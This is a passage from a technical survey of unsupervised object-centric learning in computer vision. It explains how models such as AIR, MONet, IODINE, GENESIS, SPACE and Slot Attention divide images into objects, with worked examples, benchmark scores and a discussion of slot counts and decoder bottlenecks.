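The ranking of models also depends on the metric. Karazija and colleagues adapted SPAIR, an older model that looks for each object inside a small rectangle. Their version had an FG-ARI of 77.1, well below Slot Attention's, but its mIoU of 66.0 was the highest in the benchmark. The rectangles keep its predicted objects compact, so they cannot spread across the floor.

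Slot Attention's near-perfect FG-ARI is still evidence that it can tell objects apart, but not that a slot contains an object and nothing else. A model that had found the natural units of the scene should isolate objects in this way.

### One correct answer

All these scores treat one segmentation as correct. On CLEVR, a model that gives each visible side of a cube its own slot loses points, even though the sides are real surfaces. Zimmermann and colleagues consider the task ill-defined without some indication of the level of detail required. When they gave a video model the objects' bounding boxes in the first frame, it split fewer objects on MOVi-A.

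On photographs, the correct segmentation depends on the annotators. Researchers often score the same masks twice, once against individual objects and once against classes, so a single mask over two adjacent horses counts as correct only when scored against classes. SPOT's mBO on COCO is 34.7 against objects and 44.3 against classes. In their survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024) find that researchers still don't agree on what the task is. Singh and colleagues found that mBO and mIoU poorly predict how useful the slots are.

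Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring models against annotations at several levels of detail, but they left this for future work. Such scoring would help determine what the extra slots in their experiments contained. If the slots held real parts, such as the sides of a cube, their masks should match the annotations at some finer level, whereas arbitrary patches would not match at any level.

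## Generative models that explain an image object by object

IODINE and SPAIR, which both appear in the comparisons above, are variational autoencoders. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector, and the decoder works from a random sample. Crawford and Pineau (2019), in *Spatially Invariant Unsupervised Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the training objective as

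$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Training maximizes this quantity. The first term is high when the decoder gives the image $x$ a high probability, which requires an accurate reconstruction. The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ is from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution the model assumes before it receives an image. A very specific description is far from the prior, which lowers the total, so the total is highest when the description allows an accurate reconstruction while staying close to the prior.

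Nothing in the formula refers to objects. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers trained models to represent objects by restricting what the latent vectors could describe and how the decoder could draw the image.

### Attend, Infer, Repeat

In *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016) introduced AIR, the first model in this line, which describes an image as a list of windows. Each object has a yes-or-no presence variable, three numbers for the window's size and position, and 50 numbers for the appearance of what is inside. They trained the model on 60,000 small images containing zero, one or two handwritten digits and allowed it at most three steps per image.

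Suppose an image has a 3 at the top left and a 7 at the bottom right. At the first step, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the whole image and outputs a probability that there is an object to describe. If a random draw with that probability succeeds, the network also outputs a window, say around the 3. An encoder compresses the window's contents into the 50 appearance numbers. A decoder turns those numbers into a small picture of a 3, which the model adds to a blank canvas at the window's position.

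At the second step, the network's memory contains information about the 3, so the model can place the next window around the 7. It then adds a picture of a 7 to the canvas. At the third step, the model samples "no" for presence, and the loop stops. Training then compares the canvas with the original image.

Two built-in assumptions lead the model to treat each digit as an object. The prior favours short lists, so each extra object lowers the prior probability. One large window around both digits would avoid adding a second object, but the decoder would then have to draw every pair of digits at every spacing. With one window per digit, it only has to draw ten kinds of digit, because the window sets the position.

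After training, the model counted the digits correctly, placed a window around each one and never used the third step. The digit it processed first varied between training runs, as expected when the order has no meaning.

Eslami and colleagues also trained DRAW, an older network that generates an image in 40 steps without dividing it into objects. They compared the models by free energy, the negative of the training objective, so lower is better. On images with up to two digits, DRAW reached −637 and AIR −620, so a model can achieve a good value of the objective without dividing the image into digits.

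On images with three digits, which none of the models had seen in training, AIR scored only −316. It could not count the digits, apparently because its recurrent network had learned never to predict more than two. A variant that receives the difference between the canvas and the image at each step scored −424, better than DRAW's −406, and DRAW's reconstructions left out exactly one digit. Describing objects separately thus helped when the number of objects changed, which gives the natural-units reading some support.

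The units also depend on the data. When Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on single handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, it split each character into pieces that resemble pen strokes. Digits also consist of strokes, but the strokes of one digit always move together in the digit images.

### SPAIR's grid of windows

AIR has to learn to describe a different object at every step, which gets harder as the number of objects grows. Eslami and colleagues tested it only on images with at most three objects. *Faster Attend-Infer-Repeat with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2019) adds that AIR learns slowly and tends to settle on poor solutions.

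SPAIR, by Crawford and Pineau, divides the image into a grid of cells, and each cell can propose at most one object whose centre is nearby. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, produces the features for all the cells. SPAIR therefore learns one local detector and reuses it across the image, instead of learning an order in which to visit the objects. It also stores a depth for each object so that nearer objects can cover farther ones.

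As in AIR, the prior favours few objects. Crawford and Pineau consider this necessary because the network could otherwise switch on every cell and use several windows for each object.

SPAIR was trained on crops of images that contained up to 15 digits, and its accuracy declined only gradually when it was tested on whole images of up to 20. It also served as the first stage of a system that played a simplified version of the card game SET by judging whether seven overlapping cards included a valid combination. The system was right 57.9% of the time with SPAIR's windows and 57.7% with the true ones, whereas a convolutional network without windows stayed at chance, 50.1%. SPAIR's windows were evidently good enough for this task, though neither version played well.

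All these images had single-colour backgrounds. A rectangular window describes a wall or a floor poorly, because either may surround every object in the scene.

### Dividing the pixels among components

AIR has a further limitation, which Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, trace to the way it adds its small pictures together. Adding a second object to the canvas cannot hide the one behind it. Their alternative gives each component a full-size mask and colour image, as in the weighted sum introduced earlier. The probability of an image is then

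$$p(x|z) = \prod_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\,\mu_{ik},\sigma^2)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around the colour $\mu_{ik}$ that component $k$ predicts.

The mixture formula differs from comparing the image with a weighted average of the components. Suppose a pixel is mid-grey (0.5), and two components share it equally, one predicting black (0) and the other white (1). Their average matches the pixel, so the squared error is 0. Under the mixture formula, each component has to predict the pixel on its own. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the pixel is about 270,000 times less likely than if a single component had predicted mid-grey. The formula therefore discourages components from blending their colours to match a pixel, but it doesn't determine which pixels should be grouped together.

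In MONet, an attention network chooses the masks one after another. It keeps track of the *scope* $s$, the share of each pixel that no component has yet taken:

$$s_0 = 1, \qquad m_k = s_{k-1}\,\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = s_{k-1}(1-\alpha_k)$$

At step $k$, the attention network receives the image and the current scope, and outputs the fraction $\alpha_k$ of the scope to take at each pixel. For example, the first step might cover the floor and take only 0.02 at a pixel on a red cube, leaving 0.98. If the second step takes 0.95 of that, its mask value is about 0.93 and about 0.05 remains. The last component receives everything left over, so the masks add up to 1 at each pixel.

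A single small variational autoencoder then describes each masked region with 16 numbers. The training objective ignores its errors outside the mask, so it can fill in the hidden part of a partly covered object, and it did so on CLEVR. An extra term in the objective trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the mask from the same 16 numbers, which raises the loss for regions with complicated outlines. MONet's main built-in assumption is that a good mask is one whose contents this small model can easily describe.

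Burgess and colleagues tested whether true objects make good masks in this sense. They switched off the attention network and trained the autoencoder on ObjectsRoom with masks they supplied. With the true masks, it reconstructed the images much more accurately than when it had to describe the whole image at once, while the second term was about the same. With true masks taken from a different image, it did worse than in either of those cases.

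The result supports the natural-units reading, since the true division was easier to describe than a misplaced division of the same kind. But the test did not include other divisions that fit the image, such as regions of similar colour or objects cut in half. When MONet produced its own masks on this dataset, it put the objects and the floor in separate components but merged the walls with the sky, which the true masks separate.

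Greff and colleagues measured MONet's FG-ARI at 0.962 on CLEVR6 and 0.904 on Multi-dSprites. According to the MONet paper, a model trained on rooms with one to three objects could also segment rooms with six by running for more steps. But in a later comparison, MONet's FG-ARI on the block towers of ShapeStacks was only 0.63.

### The spatial broadcast decoder

MONet's small autoencoder uses a spatial broadcast decoder, which Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) originally designed, in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, to help networks that describe a single object store its position separately from its shape and colour. A standard decoder starts from a small grid and enlarges it in stages. Its filters have no direct information about where in the image they are, so it has to learn a complicated function just to put an object in the right place.

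The broadcast decoder copies the latent vector to every position in the image and appends that position's horizontal and vertical coordinates, which run from −1 to 1. The same small convolutional network then computes every pixel's colour and mask value from these inputs. In MONet, this network has four layers of 3-by-3 filters and a final layer that outputs the red, green, blue and mask values, with about 33,000 parameters in all.

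Some images are very easy to draw this way. For a red disc of radius $r$ centred at $(a, b)$, the decoder only needs to output red and a high mask value wherever

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < r^2$$

Representing a red disc and a blue disc in one component would require two such tests and a rule for combining them, and the latent vector would have to hold both positions. If another component is available, it is easier to give each disc its own component. A possible drawback, according to Watters and colleagues, is that a standard decoder may be better at placing patterns relative to each other, which could matter for textures.

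IODINE and GENESIS use the same decoder, so their agreement on objects is weaker evidence that different learners converge than if their designs had nothing in common. When Greff and colleagues put a standard decoder into IODINE, both the segmentation score and the quality of the slots fell. A simple classifier could then predict a solid's shape and size no better from its slot than from the single vector of an ordinary variational autoencoder.

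### IODINE and repeated refinement

MONet's scope, the part of the image not yet explained, can only shrink with each step. If an early step groups half of a cube with the floor, no later step can assign that half to the same slot as the rest of the cube. IODINE instead starts with a rough estimate for every slot and improves them all together.

The model samples every slot's starting value from the same learned distribution, so the slots begin slightly different. In each round, the decoder renders the slots and the model compares the result with the image. A refinement network then updates each slot using the image, the current masks and the gradient of the training objective, which indicates how changing the slot would affect that objective. The gradient also reflects what the other slots already cover. In one example, two slots started on the same large cylinder, and after a few rounds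 one of them had moved to a different object.

Most of the improvement comes in the first three to five rounds. The slots remain stable beyond the number of rounds used in training, but they start to get worse after about two to three times that number.

Random sampling also lets IODINE find more than one way to divide an image into objects. Greff and colleagues arranged tetrominoes in a pattern that three different sets of pieces could have produced. Repeated runs on this image gave different valid divisions, and occasionally an invalid one. Giving different answers is reasonable when the pixels don't determine the objects, but it also means that the boundaries IODINE draws depend on the shapes it learned in training as well as on the image.

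IODINE assumes that the slots are independent and that its broadcast decoder can draw each one from a short vector. These assumptions work well for tetrominoes, where its FG-ARI was 0.992. On Multi-dSprites it reached 0.767, well below MONet's 0.904, mainly because its outlines were blurred. Greff and colleagues didn't know what caused the blurring.

Training IODINE with too few slots caused lasting problems, as it did with Slot Attention. When trained with three or five slots on scenes of up to six solids, IODINE learned to put several solids in each slot.

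Greff and colleagues suggest that IODINE "segmented mostly by color rather than by objects" on ImageNet because the photographs probably lack the variety of poses, lighting and distances needed to learn objects from scratch. On handwritten digits filled with texture, the model reproduced the background but mostly missed the digits. They conclude that colour is a strong cue, especially in the early rounds of refinement, though the greyscale CLEVR result shows that IODINE can segment images without it. Areas of uniform colour are also among the easiest for a broadcast decoder to draw, so the preference for colour may come partly from the architecture.

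### GENESIS and relations between components

A generative model should also be able to generate new scenes, by drawing latent vectors from the prior and decoding them. MONet and IODINE do this badly because their priors treat the components as independent, so a sampled scene can have two solid objects in the same place, or two skies and no floor.

Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, replaced the independent prior with one in which each mask depends on the masks before it:

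$$p(z^m_{1:K}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(z^m_k \mid z^m_{1:k-1})$$

Here $z^m_k$ is the latent vector for the $k$-th mask. A second latent vector describes the component's appearance and depends only on that component's mask. This design assumes that components interact through the space they occupy, while their colours and surfaces can vary separately.

After training on rendered rooms with one to three objects, GENESIS consistently generated new rooms by drawing the floor and sky first, then up to three objects, and finally the walls. On ShapeStacks, its FG-ARI was 0.73, compared with MONet's 0.63. Because FG-ARI can overlook extra splits, Engelcke and colleagues also used an overlap score weighted by object size, on which GENESIS scored 0.64 and MONet 0.52.

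The quality of the generated rooms gives less support to the idea that learning to model images well leads a model to separate objects, because models could generate comparatively realistic rooms without treating each object as a unit. Engelcke and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. GENESIS scored 80.5 and MONet 176.4. But a simplified GENESIS with one latent vector per component scored 70.2, even though it drew all the foreground objects in a single step. An ordinary variational autoencoder with one vector for the whole image scored 82.5, almost as good as GENESIS.

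The representations were also of limited use for physics. A classifier using GENESIS's latent vectors predicted whether a tower of blocks would stay up with 64.0% accuracy, compared with 60.1% using a single vector from an autoencoder with a broadcast decoder and 50% for guessing. All the experiments used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Later work varied the size of GENESIS's latent vectors to test how much its object separation depends on that size.

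### SPACE combines windows and masks

Models that give every component a full-size image need a lot of memory for crowded scenes. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020) could not run IODINE or GENESIS with 256 components on a graphics card with 22 gigabytes of memory. Their model, SPACE, uses a grid of windows for the foreground, as SPAIR does, and a small mixture of masked components for the background.

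SPACE also processes all the cells at once. SPAIR processes them in sequence so that each cell can take account of objects already found nearby, and Crawford and Pineau found these connections crucial. Lin and colleagues argued that duplicates should be rare even without them, because each cell already receives information about its surroundings from the image and two physical objects can't occupy the same place.

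In tests on rendered rooms with 18 to 24 objects, SPACE had an average precision of 0.893 and SPAIR had 0.907. Average precision measures how well the predicted boxes match the true ones, and a match here required an overlap of at least 0.5. SPACE was much faster, but it made more counting errors. In rooms with four to eight objects, its error rate was 0.040, nearly twice SPAIR's 0.021.

SPACE's windows bring back an assumption about object size. If the prior favours small windows, SPACE may cover one large object with several of them, and if it favours large windows, SPACE may miss small objects. Lin and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for objects that touch the edge of their window, to discourage SPACE from splitting large objects. This penalty also supplies information about how big an object should be.

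On images from Atari video games, IODINE and GENESIS either missed the small moving figures or put them all in one component. Crawford and Pineau's follow-up paper, *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (2019), mentions another mask-based model that grouped the 36 aliens of Space Invaders into a single object. This is an error if the goal is one slot per alien, but the aliens march in formation, so treating them as a single moving block is also sensible. SPACE's windows tend to separate the aliens whether or not they move together.

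SPACE also treated the stationary shields in Space Invaders as objects, while SPAIR, to which Lin and colleagues had added a background network, treated them as background. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to SPACE's background decoder, a broadcast decoder that is too weak to draw the shields easily, so the foreground windows draw them instead.

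## Slot Attention step by step

Slot Attention refines its slots in rounds, as IODINE does, but it matches them directly against image features instead of rendering them each round. A decoder renders the slots once, at the end. Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention on CLEVR6 in about 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

### The algorithm

A small convolutional network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors, one per position. For a CLEVR image of 128 by 128 pixels, there are 16,384 of them. Slot Attention then condenses these inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of 64 numbers each:

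1. Draw every starting slot at random from the same Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whose mean and spread are learned in training.
2. Score every input against every slot. Learned linear maps $k$ and $q$ convert inputs and slots to a common format of $D = 64$ numbers, and the score is their dot product, scaled down: $M_{ij} = k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$.
3. Turn the scores into attention with a softmax over the slots, so that each input's attention adds up to 1: $A_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}$.
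4. Give each slot a weighted mean of the inputs. The weights are $W_{ij} = A_{ij} / \sum_{l} A_{lj}$, and slot $j$ receives $u_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\, v(x_i)$, where $v$ is a third learned linear map.
5. Update each slot with a gated recurrent unit, a small network whose gates set how much of the old slot to keep and how much of $u_j$ to add. Another small network then makes a further correction.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new slots. Training uses three rounds.

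The full version also rescales the inputs and slots to a standard mean and spread before scoring them, which speeds up training.

Suppose an image has only four inputs, two from a red cube and two from a blue sphere, and there are two slots. In the first round the scores happen to be (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). For input 1, slot 1's attention is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.881$, and slot 2's is 0.119. Dividing each attention column by its total gives the weights for the mean:

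| Input | Scores | Attention, slot 1 | Attention, slot 2 | Weight, slot 1 | Weight, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cube) | 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.410 | 0.064 |
| 2 (cube) | 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.410 | 0.064 |
| 3 (sphere) | 0, 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.055 | 0.476 |
| 4 (sphere) | 0, 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.125 | 0.395 |
| Total | | 2.150 | 1.850 | 1 | 1 |

If one of the numbers in $v(x_i)$ stands for redness, and is 1 for the cube's inputs and 0 for the sphere's, slot 1 receives a redness of 0.82 and slot 2 receives 0.13. After the update, slot 1 will usually match the cube's inputs better than before and slot 2 will match them worse, so the next round divides the inputs more sharply.

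### Why the slots compete

Step 3 makes the slots compete. Each input's attention adds up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share only if another loses some. If slot 2's score for input 1 rose from 0 to 4, slot 1's share of that input would fall from 0.88 to 0.12, even though its own score stayed at 2.

Attention in most other networks normalises over the inputs instead. Slot 1's weights would then be 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06 whatever slot 2's scores were, so both slots could describe the cube. Locatello and colleagues tried this version and found it much worse. Normalising over slots also makes each input's weights sum to 1 across the slots, so every part of the image gets attention from at least one slot.

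Step 4 discards the total attention each slot received. Slot 1's attention weights sum to 2.15 and slot 2's to 1.85, but after the division each set sums to 1. A slot with almost no attention would therefore receive an update just as strong as one with half the image. Locatello and colleagues found that a plain weighted sum, which keeps these totals, made training less stable and lowered the scores. Krimmel and Achterhold (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, replaced the weighted mean with a suitably scaled sum, and their models performed better with more slots and objects than were used in training.

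### Slot Attention as clustering

Without its learned parts, Slot Attention is a version of soft k-means, a standard clustering method. Soft k-means starts with a few cluster centres, shares each data point among them according to similarity, moves each centre to the weighted mean of its points, and repeats. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned maps, the rescaling and the recurrent unit, FG-ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 98.8 to 75.5. The encoder and decoder were still trained, so simple clustering can separate many of the objects if the features are learned to suit it.

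*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) points out that because a cluster centre is only an average, two groups of features with the same mean but different spreads would produce identical slots. The Slot Mixture Module also stores the spread, and it outperformed Slot Attention at object discovery on ClevrTex.

Locatello and colleagues say that the Slot Attention module does not distinguish between grouping by object, colour or region, and that the training task has to favour grouping by object. Position information in the features also helps, since the segmentation score dropped considerably when they removed it.

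### Interchangeable slots

Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the slots, and shuffling the starting slots only shuffles the finished ones in the same way. If $\pi_x$ and $\pi_s$ are any reorderings of the inputs and slots,

$$\text{SlotAttention}(\pi_x x,\ \pi_s s) = \pi_s\,\text{SlotAttention}(x, s)$$

This holds because every step either treats all slots identically or sums over the inputs, and a sum doesn't depend on order. The order of the inputs therefore gives the module no information about where each one came from, so the encoder adds a code for each position, based on its distances from the four edges of the image.

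The symmetry is also why the starting slots have to be random. Two slots that started identical would receive identical updates in every round and stay identical. Small random differences are enough for one slot to match the cube slightly better and the other to match the sphere.

Because all the starting slots are drawn from one distribution, none of the learned parameters depends on the number of slots. A model trained with seven slots can run with eleven by drawing four more. Locatello and colleagues also tried learning a separate distribution for each slot. This made object discovery worse, and a model trained this way with seven slots has no learned distribution from which to draw an eighth.

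### The full autoencoder

For object discovery, Slot Attention sits between an encoder and a spatial broadcast decoder. The encoder has four convolutional layers. For CLEVR, the decoder copies each slot to a grid of 8 by 8 positions and enlarges it in stages to 128 by 128. A softmax across the slots then turns the decoder's raw mask values, known as alpha masks, into the final masks. The only training signal is the squared reconstruction error.

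The model thus produces two sets of masks, one from the attention in step 3 and one from the decoder. The published object-discovery scores use the decoder's masks:

| FG-ARI (%) | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 99.5 ± 0.2 (one run excluded) |
| IODINE | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 5.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| MONet | 96.2 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | Not reported |
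| Fixed-order network | 60.4 ± 6.6 | 60.3 ± 1.8 | 25.1 ± 34.3 |

On Tetrominoes, one of the five training runs divided the images into stripes instead of pieces, and Locatello and colleagues left it out of the average. Even if that run had scored 0, the average would have been about 80. The striped solution had a much higher reconstruction error, so whole pieces did better on the training objective and the run had got stuck in a worse solution. This modestly supports the natural-units reading, though it compares tetrominoes only with stripes, and only with this decoder.

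A model trained on scenes of up to six solids also segmented scenes of up to ten solids well when given eleven slots. Running more than three rounds improved the results, especially on the crowded scenes. In the first round, a slot's attention often covers parts of several solids, but by the second round it mostly covers one.

Slot Attention's score on greyscale CLEVR6 showed that it doesn't strictly need colour. On the white shapes of Multi-dSprites, it scored 69.4, close to the older model R-NEM (68.5) and IODINE (64.8). These similar scores fit the idea that overlapping white shapes limit what any model can achieve.

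Slot Attention usually spreads a plain background across all its slots. If every slot reconstructs the same grey floor, any way of dividing the floor among their masks gives the same image, so the reconstruction error is no lower when one slot holds the whole floor. When Locatello and colleagues trained five models with eleven slots, only one gave the background its own slot. All five used the same data and architecture, so whether the background got its own slot depended on the random starting point of training.

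Locatello and colleagues also tested the module without a decoder, training it to list the properties of every object in scenes of up to ten objects. They applied a small classifier to each slot. With position ignored, average precision was 94.3%, compared with 85.2% for Deep Set Prediction Networks and 19.8% for the fixed-order network. When the predicted position also had to be within 0.125 units of the true one, in a scene about six units wide, average precision fell to 0.9%, and the other methods reached at most 1.3%. In one crowded scene, the prediction for a small purple rubber sphere was a large cyan metal cylinder after the first round, a small green rubber sphere after the second, a small cyan one after the third and a small purple one after the fourth.

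The attention maps from this experiment had an FG-ARI of 78.0, even though the training data contained no masks. But the labels listed each solid separately, so the experiment is not evidence that a model would find the solids without labels specifying what counts as an object.

### Unstable training and learned starting points

Kirilenko and colleagues say that unstable training makes Slot Attention's results hard to reproduce. *Object Representations as Fixed Points* (2022) traces the problem to the repeated rounds. Training sends gradients back through every round, and each round can amplify them, more so as training goes on. The paper proposes sending gradients through only the final round. The idea is that the slots should eventually settle at a fixed point, where another round would leave them unchanged. If they have settled, the earlier rounds can be treated as a way of finding that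 point and don't need gradients.

Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*, combined this remedy with learned starting slots. Their model, BO-QSA, gives each slot its own learned starting vector instead of a random draw. But if gradients stop at the last round, they never reach the starting vectors, which therefore can't improve. Jia and colleagues solved this by adding one line before the last round:

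$$s \leftarrow \text{sg}(s) + s_0 - \text{sg}(s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting vector, and $\text{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The last two terms cancel, so the slots keep their values, but the gradient passes to $s_0$ as if the earlier rounds had not happened.

Jia and colleagues tested the parts separately on ShapeStacks and on photographs of dogs, where the score is the overlap with the true outline of the dog:

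| Starting slots | Where gradients go | ShapeStacks, FG-ARI | Dogs, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All rounds | 86.7 | 71.0 |
| Random | Last round only | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| Learned | All rounds | 88.1 | 64.5 |
| Learned | Last round only | 84.6 | 59.3 |
| Learned (BO-QSA) | Last round and starting slots | 92.9 | 82.5 |

Learned starting slots helped substantially only when combined with the extra line. On ClevrTex, BO-QSA had an FG-ARI of 80.5, compared with 62.4 for the original Slot Attention and 79.0 for random starting slots with gradients through only the last round. Most of the improvement on ClevrTex therefore seems to come from more stable training.

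BO-QSA loses some of the useful properties of slots. Each slot needs its own trained vector, so the maximum number of objects is fixed. The slots are also no longer fully interchangeable. Jia and colleagues found that individual slots specialised in particular colours on ShapeStacks, in outlines on bird photographs and in positions on images of household objects. They see this as a promising way to attach concepts to slots. But it complicates the question of natural units, because a slot that always takes the red block may be tracking its colour more than the fact that it is an object.

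### Keeping each slot in one place

The features include position codes, but nothing in the algorithm requires a slot's inputs to be near each other. A slot can end up with patches scattered across the image. Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Spotlight Attention*, added a term $\alpha_{ij}$ to each score before the softmax, to favour compact slots. A few steps of gradient descent choose these terms for each image by reducing

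$$\sum_{j<l} \exp\!\left(-\frac{|m_j - m_l|^2}{v_j + v_l}\right) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^2$$

Here $m_j$ is the centre of slot $j$'s attention, and $v_j$ is its spread (the average squared distance from the centre). The weight of the second sum, $\lambda$, keeps the added terms small. If two slots' centres are four patches apart, the pair contributes $e^{-1} = 0.37$ when each has a spread of 8, but only $e^{-4} = 0.02$ when each has a spread of 2. The formula rewards compact, well-separated slots.

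On ClevrTex, the added term raised Slot Attention's FG-ARI from 0.62 to 0.71 with eleven slots and from 0.45 to 0.65 with seven. It also raised BO-QSA's score from 0.80 to 0.87. The term made extra rounds less harmful too. With seven slots, ordinary Slot Attention's score fell from 0.45 after three rounds to 0.34 after ten, while the version with the added term still scored about 0.6 or higher after ten.

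The rule that Chakravarthy and colleagues added reflects a real property of physical objects, whose parts are usually close together. The size of the gain means the original model had not learned this rule well from ClevrTex by itself. The rule also starts from a learned map that assigns each slot to a default region and avoids areas where objects never appear, so part of the improvement may come from the typical layout of the scenes.

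### Choosing the number of slots

Random starting slots make it possible to change the number of slots, but someone still has to choose it. Zimmermann and colleagues showed in tests that models tend to split objects when they have too many slots. Several later methods start with a generous number and reduce it for each image.

*Adaptive Slot Attention* introduces AdaSlot, in which a small network gives each finished slot a probability of being kept. The model draws a yes-or-no value $Z_k$ from this probability, using a technique that still lets gradients through. It then removes the rejected slots from the masks and rescales the rest:

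$$\tilde m_k = \frac{Z_k m_k}{\sum_l Z_l m_l}$$

If three masks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a pixel and the model drops the last slot, it rescales the other two masks to 0.67 and 0.33. Setting the dropped slot to zero, rather than its mask, doesn't work because the decoder still produces a mask for it. In tests, that version put the whole image in one group.

Reconstruction alone would favour keeping every slot, so the training loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the expected number of slots kept. For MOVi and COCO, both AdaSlot and the fixed-slot models below reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels:

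| Dataset | Best fixed number | FG-ARI | Largest fixed number | FG-ARI | AdaSlot, FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 6 | 73.2 | 11 | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| MOVi-E | 9 | 76.0 | 24 | 62.0 | 76.7 |
| COCO | 6 | 41.9 | 33 | 20.8 | 39.0 |

AdaSlot clearly beats a model with far too many slots, and roughly matches one whose number of slots was chosen using the test results. On CLEVR, it almost always counted the objects correctly. On photographs, it often kept more slots than there were labelled objects, and in one case it put a girl's head, T-shirt and glove in separate slots.

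The designers still influence the slot count through the penalty weight $\lambda$. On MOVi-E, FG-ARI was 63.0 with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 75.3 at 0.1 and 33.5 at 0.5. At 1, the model merged everything. The main experiments used 0.1 for the MOVi datasets and 0.5 for COCO. What counts as one object for AdaSlot therefore depends on the penalty weight as well as the images.

Giving a fixed-slot model the correct number of objects for every image doesn't solve the problem either. The model scored 75.7 on MOVi-C and 75.0 on MOVi-E, about the same as AdaSlot, so most of the remaining errors must have some other cause.

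*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for duplicate slots instead. It keeps a list of 512 prototype slots, which it updates throughout training. After an ordinary run of Slot Attention, it matches each slot to the nearest prototype, and if several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one. A second run starts from the remaining prototypes, with random noise that fades to zero over the rounds.

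On COCO, with the same encoder and training schedule for all three methods, FG-ARI was 38.6 for Slot Attention, 35.0 for BO-QSA and 40.3 for MetaSlot. Their mBO was 27.7, 28.3 and 29.5, respectively. Without duplicate removal, MetaSlot's FG-ARI fell to 38.2. MetaSlot's gains are small, and with one type of decoder it lowered FG-ARI on ClevrTex from 82.7 to 77.6. A possible weakness is that some prototypes correspond to categories, such as keyboards or umbrellas. If two umbrellas matched the same prototype, the model would treat one as a duplicate.

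*When Slots Compete* merges slots that attend to the same place. For slots with attention maps $p$ and $q$, it measures the overlap as

$$\text{overlap}(p, q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i (p_i + q_i - p_i q_i)}$$

In the example with the cube and the sphere, the overlap is 0.15. If both slots had attention of 0.5 everywhere, it would be 0.33. The method merges the pair with the greatest overlap, recalculates the overlaps, and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the training data. The merged slot is the average of the two slots, weighted by each slot's total attention, and its attention map is the sum of their maps.

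Adding slot merging to a model that reconstructs pretrained features raised its mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C. Applying merging only after training gave about half of the Pascal gain. Switching off overlapping slots without merging them gave no improvement on Pascal when scored against classes, so the discarded slots must have held useful information about the objects. The method considers only pairs of slots, and its threshold doesn't adapt to each image.

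*QASA* (2026) scores the quality of each slot from its attention map and uses only the selected slots for reconstruction during training. At test time, all the slots compete again. Its mBO on MOVi-C is 46.9, compared with 35.6 for AdaSlot. With a simpler decoder it drops to 42.2, so part of the difference comes from the decoder.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026) still lists the preset number of slots as a limitation of Slot Attention. Its solution is to delete slots whose average attention is close to zero after training. This takes little compute, but it would probably fail on a model that spreads the background over every slot, because the spare slots would have attention too.

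## How decoder capacity decides whether objects are separated

Models trained on CLEVR usually put each object in its own slot, even though a single slot could reconstruct the whole scene with a strong enough decoder. In *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) attribute this to a *reconstruction bottleneck*. Some part of the model, usually the decoder or the slot length, is too limited to reproduce the image as a single component, so the model must divide the image to reconstruct it well.

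The divisions tend to follow objects partly because a broadcast decoder can draw two discs more easily from two slots than from one. Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021), in *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, add that the order of learning matters, because the decoder's small network learns constant and linear functions of position before more complicated ones. A slot that holds one plain ball needs only a constant colour, but a slot that holds a white ball and a grey one needs a colour that depends on position. Separate slots therefore reduce the error faster early in training, so the encoder learns to put each ball in its own slot.

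Singh and colleagues replaced Slot Attention's broadcast decoder with a more powerful convolutional network. Each slot then represented several objects, and in some cases one slot represented the entire scene. They call this trade-off the slot-decoding dilemma. A weak decoder separates objects but blurs their details, while a strong one can draw the details but tends not to separate the objects.

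### Varying the bottleneck in GENESIS

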